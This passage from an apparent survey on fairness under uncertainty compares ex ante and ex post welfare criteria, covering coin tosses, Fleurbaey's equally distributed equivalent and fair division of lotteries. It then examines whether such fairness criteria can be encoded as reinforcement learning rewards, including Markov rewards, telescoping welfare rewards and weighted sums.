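If A and B don't mind risk, c is $50, and any dislike of inequality makes the toss better. If each would accept $30 instead of the gamble, c is $30, and the toss is worse when e is $40. If c equals e, society is indifferent. State Dominance requires c to equal e, so Harsanyi's planner has to dislike inequality between A and B exactly as much as each of them dislikes risk. If A and B have different attitudes to risk, the toss is better when e is below both their values of c and worse when e is above both. When e is between the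 two values, the result depends on how society combines their prospects.

The quadratic rule meets the condition by construction. Measured in utility, a 50% chance of the good is always worth 0.5 to each person, and at λ = 0.5 the corresponding e is about 0.41. But Bradley and Stefánsson suggest in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* that a 50% chance of a good is often worth more than half as much as the good itself. If so, even a planner who adds up the value of people's prospects could prefer the toss.

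### Why not toss again?

The example of a mother with one present and two children comes from Machina's *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989). She tosses a coin to decide who gets the present. When the losing child asks for another toss, she replies that the child has already had a chance.

Bradley and Stefánsson set out the assumptions behind the objection that a planner who prefers to toss a coin should keep tossing it. *Reduction* means ranking a plan with several stages by the overall probabilities it leads to. *Consequentialism* means choosing at each moment only on the basis of what can still happen. A planner is *dynamically consistent* if she carries out the plan she chose at the start. A planner who prefers the coin and accepts both reduction and consequentialism can end up abandoning her plan.

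The economist Peter Hammond, as Epstein and Segal report, had already seen that consequentialism is incompatible with ex ante fairness. If only the future counts, then the fact that B could have won makes no difference once B has lost. Epstein and Segal therefore reject consequentialism for society. Let q be the lottery that people would have faced had the draw gone the other way, and let α be the probability it had. Society should then value any remaining option r as

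V*(r) = V(αq + (1 − α)r).

This is their rule of judging a plan halfway through by the whole original lottery.

In their example about health and money, suppose A has won the health. Had the coin landed the other way, A would have had 2 and B 12. If A and B now get a and b, their expected utilities at the start were (2 + a)/2 and (12 + b)/2. The product is

¼(24 + 12a + 2b + ab).

The 24 and the ¼ are the same for every option, so society can rank the options by ab + 12a + 2b. Keeping to the plan (a = 12, b = 2) scores 172, and giving B all the money (a = 10, b = 3) scores 156.

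The new formula no longer treats the two people alike. It gives A's utility an extra weight of 12 and B's an extra weight of only 2, because B would have done much better if the toss had gone the other way. Someone who arrived after the toss might well think the rule was biased towards the winner. But the formula is still quadratic, so the four axioms still hold for the remaining decisions, and the same update can be repeated after each further draw. A system that uses the formula has to keep a record of earlier draws.

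The updating rule would make society keep to any plan, even a bad one, because it defines society's later preferences to agree with its earlier ones. The rule therefore shows that a preference for the coin can be consistent, but doesn't by itself show why past chances should count. Epstein and Segal think respect for the process is reason enough, and add that a government that kept reopening its draws would probably lose credibility.

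Bradley and Stefánsson give a more specific reason: a second toss changes what the first one was. Suppose the planner tosses again only if A wins. B then wins half the time on the first toss and another quarter of the time on the second, so B's overall chance is three quarters and A's is one quarter. The whole procedure favours B, even though the second toss looks fair on its own. With the quadratic formula at λ = 0.5, this plan scores about 0.69, compared with 0.75 for a single toss.

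This argument doesn't show that one toss is better than two. A planner could announce that the second toss will decide, however the first one lands, and each person would still have a 50% chance. She should then go ahead with the second toss. Past chances give her a reason to stick to the procedure she chose, and since every procedure has to end at some point, she may as well choose a short one.

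Bradley and Stefánsson also consider a planner who is tempted to break her plan for efficiency. She can give a good worth 1 to R, or toss a coin between B and G, in which case the winner would get slightly less than 1 because the toss involves a small loss. A *myopic* planner tosses the coin, sees that B has won, and then gives the good to R, who would benefit more. A *sophisticated* planner foresees this and gives the good to R without a toss. A *resolute* planner tosses the coin and abides by the result.

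They think the sophisticated planner is too pessimistic, because people use coins to settle things all the time and usually respect the result. Their own planner foresees her later choices too, but she also sees a reason to keep to the plan. Breaking it would take back the chances that she had given B and G. (The example has a flaw: a coin toss between R and G would also give two people half a chance and would waste less, so an impartial planner who could do that would never choose the toss between B and G.)

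Bradley and Stefánsson go further and claim that having had a chance benefits the loser too. Henning's example of the person who loses the lottery and dies is a strong counterexample. But the reply to the child who wants another toss doesn't depend on that claim, only on the fact that the overall odds were equal and a second toss would make them unequal. The loser may still want a second toss. In Epstein and Segal's model, individuals obey independence, so what B could have won doesn't affect what B wants now, and only society's ranking depends on the past.

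### Nature's lottery

Harsanyi also objected that an official lottery was superfluous because a natural lottery had already taken place before anybody was born. More precisely, he is asking the impartial observer to treat an accident of birth as just as good as a life chance. Grant and colleagues prove that, given their other assumptions, an observer who does this must be a utilitarian. Harsanyi's reply to Diamond therefore already contains the conclusion it is meant to support, at least for anyone who accepts the rest of their framework.

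Epstein and Segal's answer, that people may already have had their chance, follows from the wording of their axiom. The axiom recommends a lottery between two options only if society finds them equally good, and it doesn't require a government to provide the randomness. If always drafting the green-eyed man counts as a natural lottery, then drafting the blue-eyed man instead would break a settled procedure, much like tossing a coin again after A has won.

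These answers differ on the draft. Under Epstein and Segal's theory, society may treat the fixed rule as a fair lottery. An observer who strictly prefers life chances would want a real draw, because the fixed rule sends the green-eyed man to war for certain. The rule looks like a gamble only because she imagines a lottery over identities.

The second answer seems closer to what the green-eyed man would say. He could reasonably ask when he had a chance of staying at home. To say that he had one before birth, we have to imagine that he already existed, with a name but no genes, and that he might have received the blue-eyed man's genes. Epstein and Segal describe this picture when they discuss Harsanyi's examples, but they say that their own model doesn't depend on it.

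Natural lotteries also occur during people's lives, and these are harder to dismiss because we can count the chances people had without assuming that anyone existed before birth. If two healthy people face the same risk of kidney failure and one of them falls ill, they did have the same prospect beforehand.

### Which randomness counts

Every formula in this section uses probabilities without specifying what they measure. They could describe a physical process, such as a coin in the air, or somebody's ignorance of a result that is already fixed.

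Once Henning's rescuer has written down a name, the two people in danger have equal prospects only as far as they know. Bradley and Stefánsson use "chance" to mean the objective probability of a result, not anyone's degree of belief, so by their definition one of the two has no chance of rescue.

If ignorance of the outcome is enough to make a selection fair, fairness is very easy to achieve. A government could always draft whoever has the lowest identity number and call it a lottery, as long as it adopted the rule before finding out who that was. But requiring physical chance excludes too much. Computers often run lotteries with a formula that turns a starting number into a scrambled sequence, and the same starting number always gives the same winner. Few people would call such a draw unfair if nobody could know or influence the starting number.

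Bradley and Stefánsson advise a planner who wants to be fair to settle who wins on heads and who wins on tails before she learns how the coin landed. This advice suggests a middle position. It concerns what she knows, and it would make sense even if the coin had already landed under a cup. A plausible test is whether anyone who sets the rule, or could change it, knows whom it will favour. Choosing by the lowest identity number fails this test if officials can look up the numbers and change the rule before applying it, while using a sealed starting number passes.

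A learning system raises the same problem in a less obvious way, because its expected returns average over everything that varies between episodes. A simulator for the delivery company might randomly assign ten customers to ten houses at the start of each episode, with one house at the top of a steep hill. A policy that never delivers to that house gives every customer the same expected return, since each lives there in a tenth of the episodes. In the real town, one woman lives on the hill and never gets a parcel. The expected returns show this inequality only if the designer calculates them for each person with the addresses held fixed.

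## Fairness in results

A list of each person's expected return, even if calculated correctly, leaves out whether people do well at the same time. That was the only difference between the two coin tosses for Ann's and Bob's fruit. Now suppose A and B each have a 50% chance of a good worth 1, decided by a coin toss in one of two ways. Either both win or neither does, or exactly one of them wins.

| Coin toss | Heads | Tails | E[Σu] | W(E[u]) | E[W(u)] |
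|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win or lose together | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Exactly one wins | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

W here is the Gini function (3x₁ + x₂)/4, where x₁ is the lower utility. Each person faces the same gamble in both rows, so the expected sum and the welfare of expectations don't change. Expected welfare is twice as high when A and B win or lose together. Fleurbaey (2006), in *Assessing risky social decisions*, credits the comparison to the philosopher John Broome and finds the shared toss intuitively better, since nobody's chances are worse and the results are less unequal.

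*Ex post fairness* is a property of each distribution that people might end up with, which expected welfare averages over chance.

Some welfare functions that favour equality still give both tosses the same score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) defines *prioritarianism* as ranking outcomes by g(u₁) + … + g(uₙ), where g is increasing and strictly concave. If g is the square root, winning together scores 2 and losing together scores 0, for an average of 1. A result with exactly one winner also scores 1. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so each person's part depends only on her own gamble. Shared luck can matter only if W does not split into a separate part for each person. The Gini function, the minimum and the geometric mean do not split this way.

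Many people have the opposite preference when lives are at stake. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney noted that they would rather accept one certain death than an even chance of two deaths or none. Fleurbaey suspects that this preference is an illusion. A one-in-n chance that n people all gain $10 seems better than one person gaining $10 for certain. By symmetry, the same should hold for losses, and death is only a larger loss. But he allows that many deaths at once may prevent far more descendants from being born than the same number of scattered deaths. In that case the large disaster is worse, for reasons unrelated to distribution.

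### A harm that is certain to fall on somebody

Fleurbaey argues against the ex ante view with an example about climate change. In one scenario, people near the poles gain and people near the equator suffer, and in the other the reverse happens. Suppose both groups have a utility of 5 without climate change. With it, their utilities are equally likely to be (9, 1) or (1, 9).

Everyone expects 5 with or without the change, so a planner who maximises W(E[u]) is indifferent to it. Yet the same W ranks (5, 5) above both possible results, (9, 1) and (1, 9), so she is certain that the change will turn out to be bad.

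This is harder to defend than Diamond's preference for a coin toss. The coin gave B a chance B would not otherwise have had. Here both groups have equal prospects with or without the change, so fair chances are no reason to accept it.

Ex post views can go wrong too. Suppose the change would leave either everyone with 9 or everyone with 1, and each person is indifferent between this risk and the certain 5 they would have without the change. The sum of square roots averages 4 with the change and is about 4.47 without it, so a planner who maximises that average opposes the change. She is more cautious than the people affected, even though the change would create no inequality to justify her caution.

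Fleurbaey solves this with the *equally distributed equivalent*, e(u). It is the utility that, if everyone had it, would make an outcome exactly as good as u. For square roots,

e(u) = ( (√u₁ + … + √uₙ)/n )²,

so e(9, 1) = ((3 + 1)/2)² = 4. The planner then averages e over chance.

| Option | Results | Each person expects | Average sum of roots | Average of e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | (5, 5) for certain | 5 | 4.47 | 5 |
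| Opposite fates | (9, 1) or (1, 9) | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Shared fate | (9, 9) or (1, 1) | 5 | 4 | 5 |

When outcomes don't involve chance, the sum of roots and e rank them in the same order. The two measures differ only in scale, but scale matters when we average over chance. If the planner judges by the average of e, the planner opposes the change only when it creates inequality.

Fleurbaey derives this form from State Dominance and two further conditions. The first is that an option is better if everyone is sure to be better off under it. The second is that when everyone's results are equal in every possible outcome, the planner should follow their expected utility. The proof replaces each outcome with an equal distribution that is just as good, so that the second condition settles the ranking. If the ranking is also continuous, the planner has to maximise the average of e.

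A p-mean gives a score of 5 to a group in which everyone has 5, and so does a Gini function whose weights add up to 1. The sum of logarithms ranks outcomes that involve no chance just as the geometric mean does, but it isn't on this scale, so averaging it over uncertain outcomes brings back the extra caution about risk. Gini functions also agree with everyone's expected utility even when people are unequal, as long as nobody's rank depends on chance.

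### The trouble with bystanders

Suppose Ann will get 4 or 0 on a coin toss, while Bob has 2 either way. Ann would be equally happy with a certain 2. With square roots, e is about 2.91 if she wins and 0.5 if she loses, for an average of 1.71. If she gets a certain 2, e is 2. The planner therefore prefers to give her the certain 2, although Bob gains nothing from it and Ann would have been free to gamble if she were the only person involved.

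In real life, only the dead face no risk. If the population includes them, how well past generations lived can affect which risks the living may take. Leaving them out also causes a problem, because the evaluation would then change as people died.

Fleurbaey shows that this is a problem for anyone who dislikes inequality. Consider three options:

- Ann gets 4.01 or 0.01, and Bob gets 2.
- Both get 2.
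- Both get 2.99 or both get 0.99.

Ann's gamble raises her expected utility to 2.01 and doesn't affect Bob, so it seems better than 2 each. And 2 each is better than a shared gamble in which both expect 1.99, so Ann's gamble should be better than the shared one. But the shared gamble gives (2.99, 2.99) on heads and (0.99, 0.99) on tails, while Ann's gives (4.01, 2) and (0.01, 2). In both cases the shared result is more equal and has almost the same total. A planner who dislikes inequality enough to prefer the equal results will find the shared gamble better however the coin lands, which contradicts the first ranking. With fractions smaller than 0.01, the contradiction arises for any dislike of inequality. Respecting both dominance and the wishes of people whose risks affect nobody else therefore leads to a weighted sum of expected utilities.

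That is one of the better arguments for the expected sum, because it requires much less than Harsanyi's unanimity premise. *Ex post approaches to prioritarianism and sufficientarianism* (Adler, Bossert and colleagues, 2025) builds on a condition that makes unaffected people irrelevant. The sum of concave utilities satisfies such a condition, since Bob's term is the same in every option, but it also rules out Ann's gamble.

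### Deciding with full information

In 2009 the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force advised against routine breast cancer screening for women in their forties because it judged that the expected harms slightly outweighed the expected benefits for each woman. But routine screening would have helped the few whose undiagnosed cancers would otherwise leave them among the worst off.

*Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve, 2012) reduces the problem to a case of two boys, Adam and Bill, who will soon go blind unless a stranger called Teresa helps them. One medicine leaves both with a considerable impairment (a utility of 0.8). Another lets one boy keep his excellent vision (1) and leaves the other with a severe impairment (0.65), and each boy is equally likely to be the one who keeps his vision. The risky medicine therefore gives each boy an expected utility of 0.825,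 so a guardian who cared only about Adam would choose it, as would one who cared only about Bill.

Suppose Teresa would choose 0.8 for each boy if she knew which one would lose. The Gini function ranks this choice higher, at 0.8 against 0.74 for the unequal alternative. (The geometric mean ranks it lower, since the alternative scores √0.65, or about 0.806, so the example needs a stronger dislike of inequality than the geometric mean reflects.) Teresa would make the same choice whether the loser were Bill or Adam. She therefore already knows what she would choose with full information, and Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should choose it now.

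Both guardians want the risky medicine. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve imagine a case in which Teresa knows Bill will lose, while his guardian still thinks the chances are even. She couldn't justify the risky medicine to Bill by pointing out that his guardian had agreed to it, because the guardian agreed out of ignorance. The guardians are ignorant in the original case too. A defender of the ex ante view can reply that Teresa would be withholding information in the imagined case and has none to withhold in the original. This difference is real, but it doesn't affect the main argument, which depends on what Teresa knows about her own choice, not on whether she has been honest with the guardians.

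The argument doesn't apply if Adam is the only patient. Teresa would then choose the risky medicine if she knew it would preserve his full sight, and the safe one if she knew it wouldn't. Without knowing the outcome, she can't infer which she would choose if she did know, so she may follow his expected utility. The same is true if both boys would gain or lose together.

The argument is also compatible with a concern for fair chances. If it matters that the boy who loses had an even chance of full sight, Teresa can count that as part of the outcome and ask whether it makes up for the inequality. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve don't say whether it does.

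Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve chose children as the patients to keep autonomy out of the example. Adults might insist on taking the gamble, but Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve answer that respect for autonomy covers only choices that a person has a right to make, and the medicine belongs to Teresa. They accept that an agent whom both patients had hired would have good reason to do what both wanted. Many automated systems, such as a scheduling assistant that two colleagues share, seem more like hired agents than like Teresa.

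### When everyone prefers the gamble

Adam and Bill's case shows a drawback of ex post fairness. *Inequality and Uncertainty* (Adler and Sanchirico, 2006) gives an example in which the drawback is larger. Janet and John start out equally well off. One policy tosses a coin and gives the winner 900 units of well-being, while another gives each of them 400. Both people expect 450 from the toss, so both would choose it. But the Gini function assigns 225 to either result of the toss and 400 to the certain policy, so a planner who maximises expected welfare would choose the certain policy against both their preferences.

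Every continuous W that favours equality leads to such conflicts. Any fair toss that swaps two unequal positions can produce one. For example, a toss between (9, 1) and (1, 9) gives each person an expected 5, and (5, 5) is better on W than either result. After a small enough cut to both 5s, the equal outcome is still better on W, but both people would prefer the toss. If W is the sum of the square roots, this is true of any equal amount between 4 and 5.

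Adler and Sanchirico don't think this should worry an egalitarian. Janet and John each consider only their own well-being, while the planner also cares about how it is distributed, so the planner was bound to disagree with them at some point. Fleurbaey adds that people agree on a gamble only because they don't know the result. If they knew it, the future winner would favour the toss and the future loser would oppose it, and an egalitarian would side with the loser.

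Defenders of the ex ante view can answer that Janet and John would sign a contract to toss the coin, and that the contract would harm nobody else. They can fairly ask why the planner's taste for equality should count for more than the agreement of everyone that taste is supposed to protect. Adler and Sanchirico reply that the best-known contract theories, those of John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon, don't make expected well-being the only thing the parties care about. That is true, but it leaves open whether a different contract theory could.

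A more basic difficulty is that "everyone's prospects" depend on how we identify people. Mahtani, in *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle*, argues that the principle isn't completely defined. If we identify the two people as Janet and John, each expects 450. If we identify them as "whoever wins" and "whoever loses", one expects 900 and the other nothing, so the toss no longer improves everyone's prospects.

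Compensation could remove the conflict. If the winner of the 900 could hand over half of it without loss, both would have 450 and nobody would object to the toss. In practice, some of what is transferred is lost. Adler and Sanchirico consider two equally likely results, (150, 200) and (250, 100), and a scheme that takes 25 from whoever is ahead and gives 24 to the other person. An ex post planner may well accept the loss of one unit, because the gap shrinks in both cases. An ex ante planner has no reason to, because the scheme lowers each person's expected utility by half a unit. But once she sees the result, she may want to make the transfer. She might therefore commit beforehand not to make it, which Adler and Sanchirico regard as irrational. Epstein and Segal's rule of judging a plan by the whole original lottery avoids the inconsistency, but it requires her to leave the loser uncompensated.

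Repetition also narrows the gap. Suppose Janet and John face the same choice every week, with a fresh toss each time, and the planner applies the Gini function to their totals. After one week, the toss is worth 225 and the certain policy 400. After 100 weeks, whoever has won more tosses will be ahead by about 7,200 units on average, out of a combined 90,000. The tosses are then worth about 43,200 and the certain policy 40,000. The tosses overtake the certain policy at 14 weeks. The conflict is therefore most serious for large, one-time decisions.

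### Other people's luck and one's own risk

Fudenberg and Levine prove that someone who cares about shared luck can't have a fixed attitude to her own risks. Their Theorem 3 concerns a person choosing between coin flips that affect both her and somebody else. It states that three conditions contradict each other if her preferences are transitive:

- For some coin flip, she would rather that the two of them did well or badly together than that one did well while the other did badly.
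- If she prefers one gamble for herself to another while the other person's results stay fixed, she keeps that preference whatever those fixed results are.
- Swapping the labels "heads" and "tails" makes no difference to her.

Suppose the other person wins on tails. Because she prefers shared luck, she would rather win on tails than on heads. By the second condition, she must still prefer to win on tails when the other person wins on heads, even though exactly one of them would then win. She now prefers opposite luck to shared luck, which, apart from the labels, reverses her first preference.

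The second condition says only that she can judge her own risks without checking how others are doing. Any welfare function of people's expected utilities meets it if the function increases with hers. A sum of concave utilities also meets it, which is why neither could distinguish between the two coin tosses at the start of this section. An engineer who wants ex post fairness can't evaluate each person's gamble separately and then combine the results, because how much it matters that A loses depends on what B has when that happens.

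### Mixing the two

In 1997, Elchanan Ben-Porath, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed taking a weighted sum of an ex ante and an ex post criterion. With the Gini function and equal weights, always giving the good to A scores 0.25, tossing a coin for it scores 0.375, and wasteful sharing, which gives each person 0.45, scores 0.45. Many people would probably rank the three options this way, but none of the three basic objectives could produce this ranking. If A and B win or lose together on a coin toss, the score is 0.5.

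Fudenberg and Levine do something similar with Fehr and Schmidt's model, combining the average utility of the results with the utility of average incomes. If the results have weight γ, a coin toss that gives either both people or neither one unit of money is better by γ(α + β)/2 than one that gives it to only one of them. If γ is above zero but small enough, the person cares about fair chances as well as fair results. Kota Saito's *Social Preferences under Risk* (2013) derives a formula of this kind from axioms. Gajdos and Maurin's *Unequal Uncertainties and Uncertain Inequalities* (2004) shows more generally that a few conditions on how society ranks uncertain incomes rule out both pure views and require something strictly in between.

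Fleurbaey objects that a mixture combines the drawbacks of its parts. For example, the toss between (9, 1) and (1, 9) has an ex ante value of 5 and an ex post value, using e, of 4, so an equal mixture gives it 4.5. The mixture therefore ranks the toss above a certain 4.2 for each person, although either result of the toss is worse than that. It also ranks the toss below a certain 4.8 each, although both people would prefer to toss. The first mistake comes from the ex ante view and the second from the ex post view, but the mixture halves the range of certain amounts over which each occurs, which some people will think a reasonable compromise.

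*Accounting for Ex Ante Fairness in Ex Post Welfare Assessment* (Bardier, Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2022) takes up a different approach, which keeps the ex post form but includes fair chances in what it assesses. Fleurbaey had sketched one version in 2006, in which the value of a life depends on a person's prospects while she waits and what she finally gets. The coin is then better than "always A" because the loser at least had something to hope for. Curiously, this also implies that the draw should take place as late as possible, so that the hope lasts longer.

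### Guarantees before and after

Researchers in fair division, who study how to split items among people with different tastes, usually ask for a guarantee of each kind instead of a weighted score. An allocation is *envy-free* if nobody would prefer somebody else's share. This is often impossible when items can't be divided, so a common substitute is *envy-freeness up to one item*, which allows envy only if removing a single item from the other person's share would eliminate it.

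"Best of both worlds" methods look for a lottery that is envy-free in expectation and always produces a result that is envy-free up to one item. If two people are dividing three identical items, tossing a coin for all three gives them equal prospects, but the loser gets nothing and would still envy the winner if one item were removed. Giving each person one item and tossing a coin for the third meets both requirements. With only one item, even always giving it to the same person meets the requirement on results, because removing that item leaves nothing to envy. The guarantee on results therefore helps little in such cases, where fairness is hardest to achieve.

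In those methods the lottery decides who gets what, but in *Fair Division of Lotteries* the items themselves are uncertain. In one example, Tina fishes only for tuna and Sam only for salmon, and they have to divide three fishing grounds. Two yield 5 tons of each fish. The third is unexplored and, separately for each species, has a 1% chance of containing 1,000 tons and otherwise contains none.

If Tina takes both known grounds and Sam takes the unexplored one, each expects 10 tons, and neither envies the other beforehand. The result is envy-free only if the unexplored ground has salmon for Sam and no tuna for Tina, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. Alternatively, each could take one known ground, and Sam could also take the unexplored one. Tina then expects 5 tons but would expect 15 in Sam's place, so she envies him beforehand. But she will envy the result only if the unexplored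 ground has tuna, so the probability of no envy afterward is 0.99.

The conflict depends on how extreme the unexplored ground is. If each ground's catches of tuna and salmon independently follow the same Poisson distribution, a standard model for counting events, an allocation that is envy-free in expectation also has the highest possible chance of being envy-free in the result. Measuring only the probability of envy also ignores its size, so missing 1,000 tons of tuna counts the same as missing 5.

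In this example, the scale of W also affects which division scores higher. *Fair Division of Lotteries* measures Nash welfare by the product of utilities, without taking the root. Because Tina's and Sam's catches are independent, the expected product is the product of their expected catches, which is 10 × 10 = 100 when Sam gets only the unexplored ground and 5 × 15 = 75 when he also gets a known one. The expected geometric mean is about 1 in the first case and 5.7 in the second. The two measures rank divisions identically when catches are certain, but here a system that maximised the expected product would choose the division that leaves Sam with no fish 99% of the time.

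## Whether fairness can be written into the reward

A designer can use a welfare function to rank policies, but most learning algorithms accept only a numerical reward at each step. If Sutton's reward hypothesis is true without exception, a designer who wants fairness only has to find the right rewards.

### Three levels of objective

A designer can assign a number to each step, to each episode, or to the distribution of episodes that a policy produces. Here h denotes an episode, L denotes the distribution, and sₜ and aₜ denote the state and action at step t.

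| Level | Objective | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward per step | E[Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ)] | Expected sum, E[Σu] |
| Value per episode | E[f(h)] | Expected welfare, E[W(u)] |
| Value per distribution | F(L) | Welfare of expectations, W(E[u]) |

Each row includes the rows above it, because adding up step rewards is one way to value an episode, and averaging episode values is one way to value a distribution. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective by the policy rankings each can produce. It proves that applying functions of several returns before averaging can produce the same rankings as episode values, while applying them after averaging can produce the same rankings as values for distributions, a strictly larger set. The second result may require a separate reward function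 for every combination of state, action and next state, so a problem with 10 states and 4 actions could need 400.

A single number can record what several people each received. Suppose the reward is 1 for each of A's parcels and 0.01 for each of B's. A return of 3.05 then means that A got three parcels and B got five, so a designer could decode the digits and apply any W to them. Subramani and colleagues use a similar encoding in one of their proofs, though they note that computers store numbers with limited precision. The limits of rewards come from the algorithm, which adds up the rewards and averages the totals without decoding them.

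### Which rankings an episode value can produce

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, look for the exact conditions under which Sutton's hypothesis holds. They start with someone who ranks probability distributions over histories, each of which records everything the system observed and did. The environment limits which distributions are possible but does not affect the ranking.

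The middle row of the table follows from an earlier theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. A ranking of lotteries matches the expected value of some function of the outcomes if and only if it satisfies the four axioms of expected utility theory, which are completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Subramani and colleagues point out that episodes can serve as the outcomes if only finitely many are possible. In that case, a complete and transitive ranking of lotteries over episodes that doesn't match the expected value of any function of the episodes must violate continuity or independence.

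Some ordinary fairness requirements violate independence. For example, a designer might maximise the expected sum of utilities on condition that A and B each expect at least 0.2. Sharing the good wastefully gives each of them 0.45, which meets the condition. "Always A" fails it because B gets nothing, so sharing ranks higher. If each option is mixed half and half with always giving the good to B, the mixture with sharing gives expected utilities of (0.225, 0.725), a sum of 0.95, and the mixture with "always A" gives (0.5, 0.5), a sum of 1. Both mixtures meet the condition, so the one with "always A" now ranks higher. Bowling and colleagues describe the same kind of reversal for constrained problems in general.

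A guaranteed minimum chance is just as hard to express. Suppose B should have at least a 25% chance of the good, and any chance above that is equally acceptable. If f is higher when B gets the good, the system will give it to B every time. If f is higher when A gets it, the system will never give it to B. If f is the same either way, a 1% chance for B is as good as a 25% chance. Subramani and colleagues use a threshold of this kind to prove that some objectives at the third level have no equivalent at the second.

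They also wonder how much a designer gains by going beyond episode values if preferences ought to obey the axioms anyway. A defender of expected reward will answer "nothing", but this repeats Diamond's dispute with Harsanyi. The theorem shows which axiom a supporter of the coin has to reject, but it doesn't show that rejecting it is a mistake.

### Rewards without memory

The designer still has to turn the value of an episode into a reward for each step. Bowling and colleagues note that the reward for a step can always be the amount by which the step changes the value of the history. But that reward may depend on everything since the start, and standard algorithms assume a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the latest step.

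David Abel and colleagues give an example in which a system acts in two states, and the acceptable policies are those that choose a different action in each. If the states are Monday and Tuesday, and the actions are lending a tool to A or to B, the example becomes a rule about taking turns. Let r(Tue, A) be the reward for lending the tool to A on Tuesday. If A had it on Monday, lending it to B should be better, so r(Tue, B) must exceed r(Tue, A). If B had it on Monday, r(Tue, A) must exceed r(Tue, B). No pair of numbers meets both requirements.

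Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom that rules out such preferences. Suppose a fair coin will select one of two histories, h₁ or h₂. Without discounting, the axiom requires indifference between placing a step t before h₁ and placing it before h₂, so a step must add the same value whatever follows it. Their main theorem is that a ranking satisfies all five axioms if and only if it matches the expected total of a Markov reward, with a discount that may vary from step to step.

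Someone who values taking turns violates the fifth axiom. Let t be lending the tool to A on Monday, and the two histories be lending it to A or to B on Tuesday. Putting t before B's turn creates a chance that A and B each get a day, while putting it before A's turn creates a chance that A gets both days. The simple remedy is to include Monday's borrower in the system's description of Tuesday.

### Paying for fair results

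The same remedy makes ex post fairness fit. Let Rₜ be the list of everyone's returns after step t, with R₀ all zeros, and pay the system

rₜ = W(Rₜ) − W(Rₜ₋₁).

When the rewards are added up, every intermediate term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel (the sum is *telescoping*). The total is W(u) − W(0), where u is the final list of returns. W(0) is the same for every policy, so maximising the expected total maximises E[W(u)].

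Suppose a system hands out two identical goods, one after the other, and W is the Gini function (3x₁ + x₂)/4. Giving the first good to A raises W from 0 to 0.25, so the reward is 0.25. Giving the second to B raises W to 1, for a reward of 0.75, while giving it to A raises W only to 0.5, for a reward of 0.25. The second reward depends on who got the first good, so the system has to observe the returns so far. The reward is Markov again once those returns are added to the state.

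Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, use both devices to limit the number of harmful acts in each episode. They point out that the telescoping is exact only without discounting. If each step's delay reduces a reward by 10%, reaching a W of 0.95 now is worth more than reaching 1 at the next step. W must also be defined for every list of returns along the way, which rules out the sum of logarithms when people start from zero. A designer can avoid that problem by giving a reward of W(u) only at the end, but the system then gets no earlier signal about which steps helped.

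Remembering returns can mean tracking many possibilities. If a system hands out up to 10 identical goods, there are 66 possible lists of individual totals for two people and 184,756 for ten. This is a practical difficulty, but it doesn't limit which ex post welfare functions a reward can express.

### Why fair chances do not fit

The argument about averages that ruled out a preference for Diamond's coin also applies to policies. Let J(π) = E[f(h)] be the expected episode value of policy π. A policy that follows π₁ with probability q and π₂ otherwise scores qJ(π₁) + (1 − q)J(π₂), which cannot exceed the larger of J(π₁) and J(π₂). The fair coin is such a mixture of "always A" and "always B", so no f can rank it above both, whereas the geometric mean of expected utilities does. The same limit applies to per-step rewards, even ones that depend on the whole history, because their sum is also an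 episode value.

The proof also applies to the mixed criterion of Ben-Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler, which likewise ranks the coin above either certain option.

In some special cases, a reward can rank policies by the lowest expected return among the affected parties. If B does worse than A under every possible policy, the lower of their two expected returns is always B's, so a designer can reward the system for B's return. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that a Markov reward can express such a ranking only in cases like this one, where one return is never above the others.

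Their general theorem is that if some Markov reward reproduces a ranking of policies based on several expected returns, then a fixed weighted sum of the original rewards does too. They describe this as a version of Harsanyi's theorem for reinforcement learning. It needs its own proof because Harsanyi considered every lottery over a finite set of outcomes, while the policies in a given environment may produce only some of the lotteries over an infinite set of episodes.

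### Weights that make the fair policy optimal

A reward could fail to reproduce the whole ranking and still make the best policy come out on top. With suitable weights, this is always possible for a concave W. Let u* be the list of expected utilities that maximises W, and let u be any other achievable list. Mixing a little of u's policy into the best one moves the list slightly from u* towards u, and W can't rise, because u* was already the best. If W is smooth, this means that

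Σᵢ wᵢ(uᵢ − uᵢ*) ≤ 0,

where wᵢ is the rate at which W increases with person i's utility at u*. So u* also has the highest weighted sum, and a designer who pays Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ at every step makes the fair policy optimal. If W has corners, as the minimum does, suitable weights still exist, but these slopes may not supply them.

For A and B, the geometric mean has equal slopes at (0.5, 0.5), so the weights are equal. If the system gives A the good with probability p, the weighted reward is proportional to p + (1 − p), which is 1 for every p. The fair coin is optimal, but so are "always A" and a coin that gives B one chance in a hundred. With unequal weights, the reward is highest when the system always gives the good to the person with the larger weight.

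The tie also occurs when the two parties value the good differently. If the good is worth 1 to A and 0.8 to B, the quadratic rule with λ = 0.5 gives B a chance of about 38%. Weights on the two utilities make that policy optimal only if they count B's utility 1.25 times as much as A's, and every probability then gets the same score.

Weights work better when the fair result doesn't require chance. Suppose A and B divide a day's use of a machine, and a share h of the day gives a person a utility of √h. With a weight of 1 each, half a day each scores about 1.41 and giving A the whole day scores 1, so the equal division is the only optimum. But if a policy is fair only because it randomises between two others, its expected score is an average of theirs and can't be higher than both.

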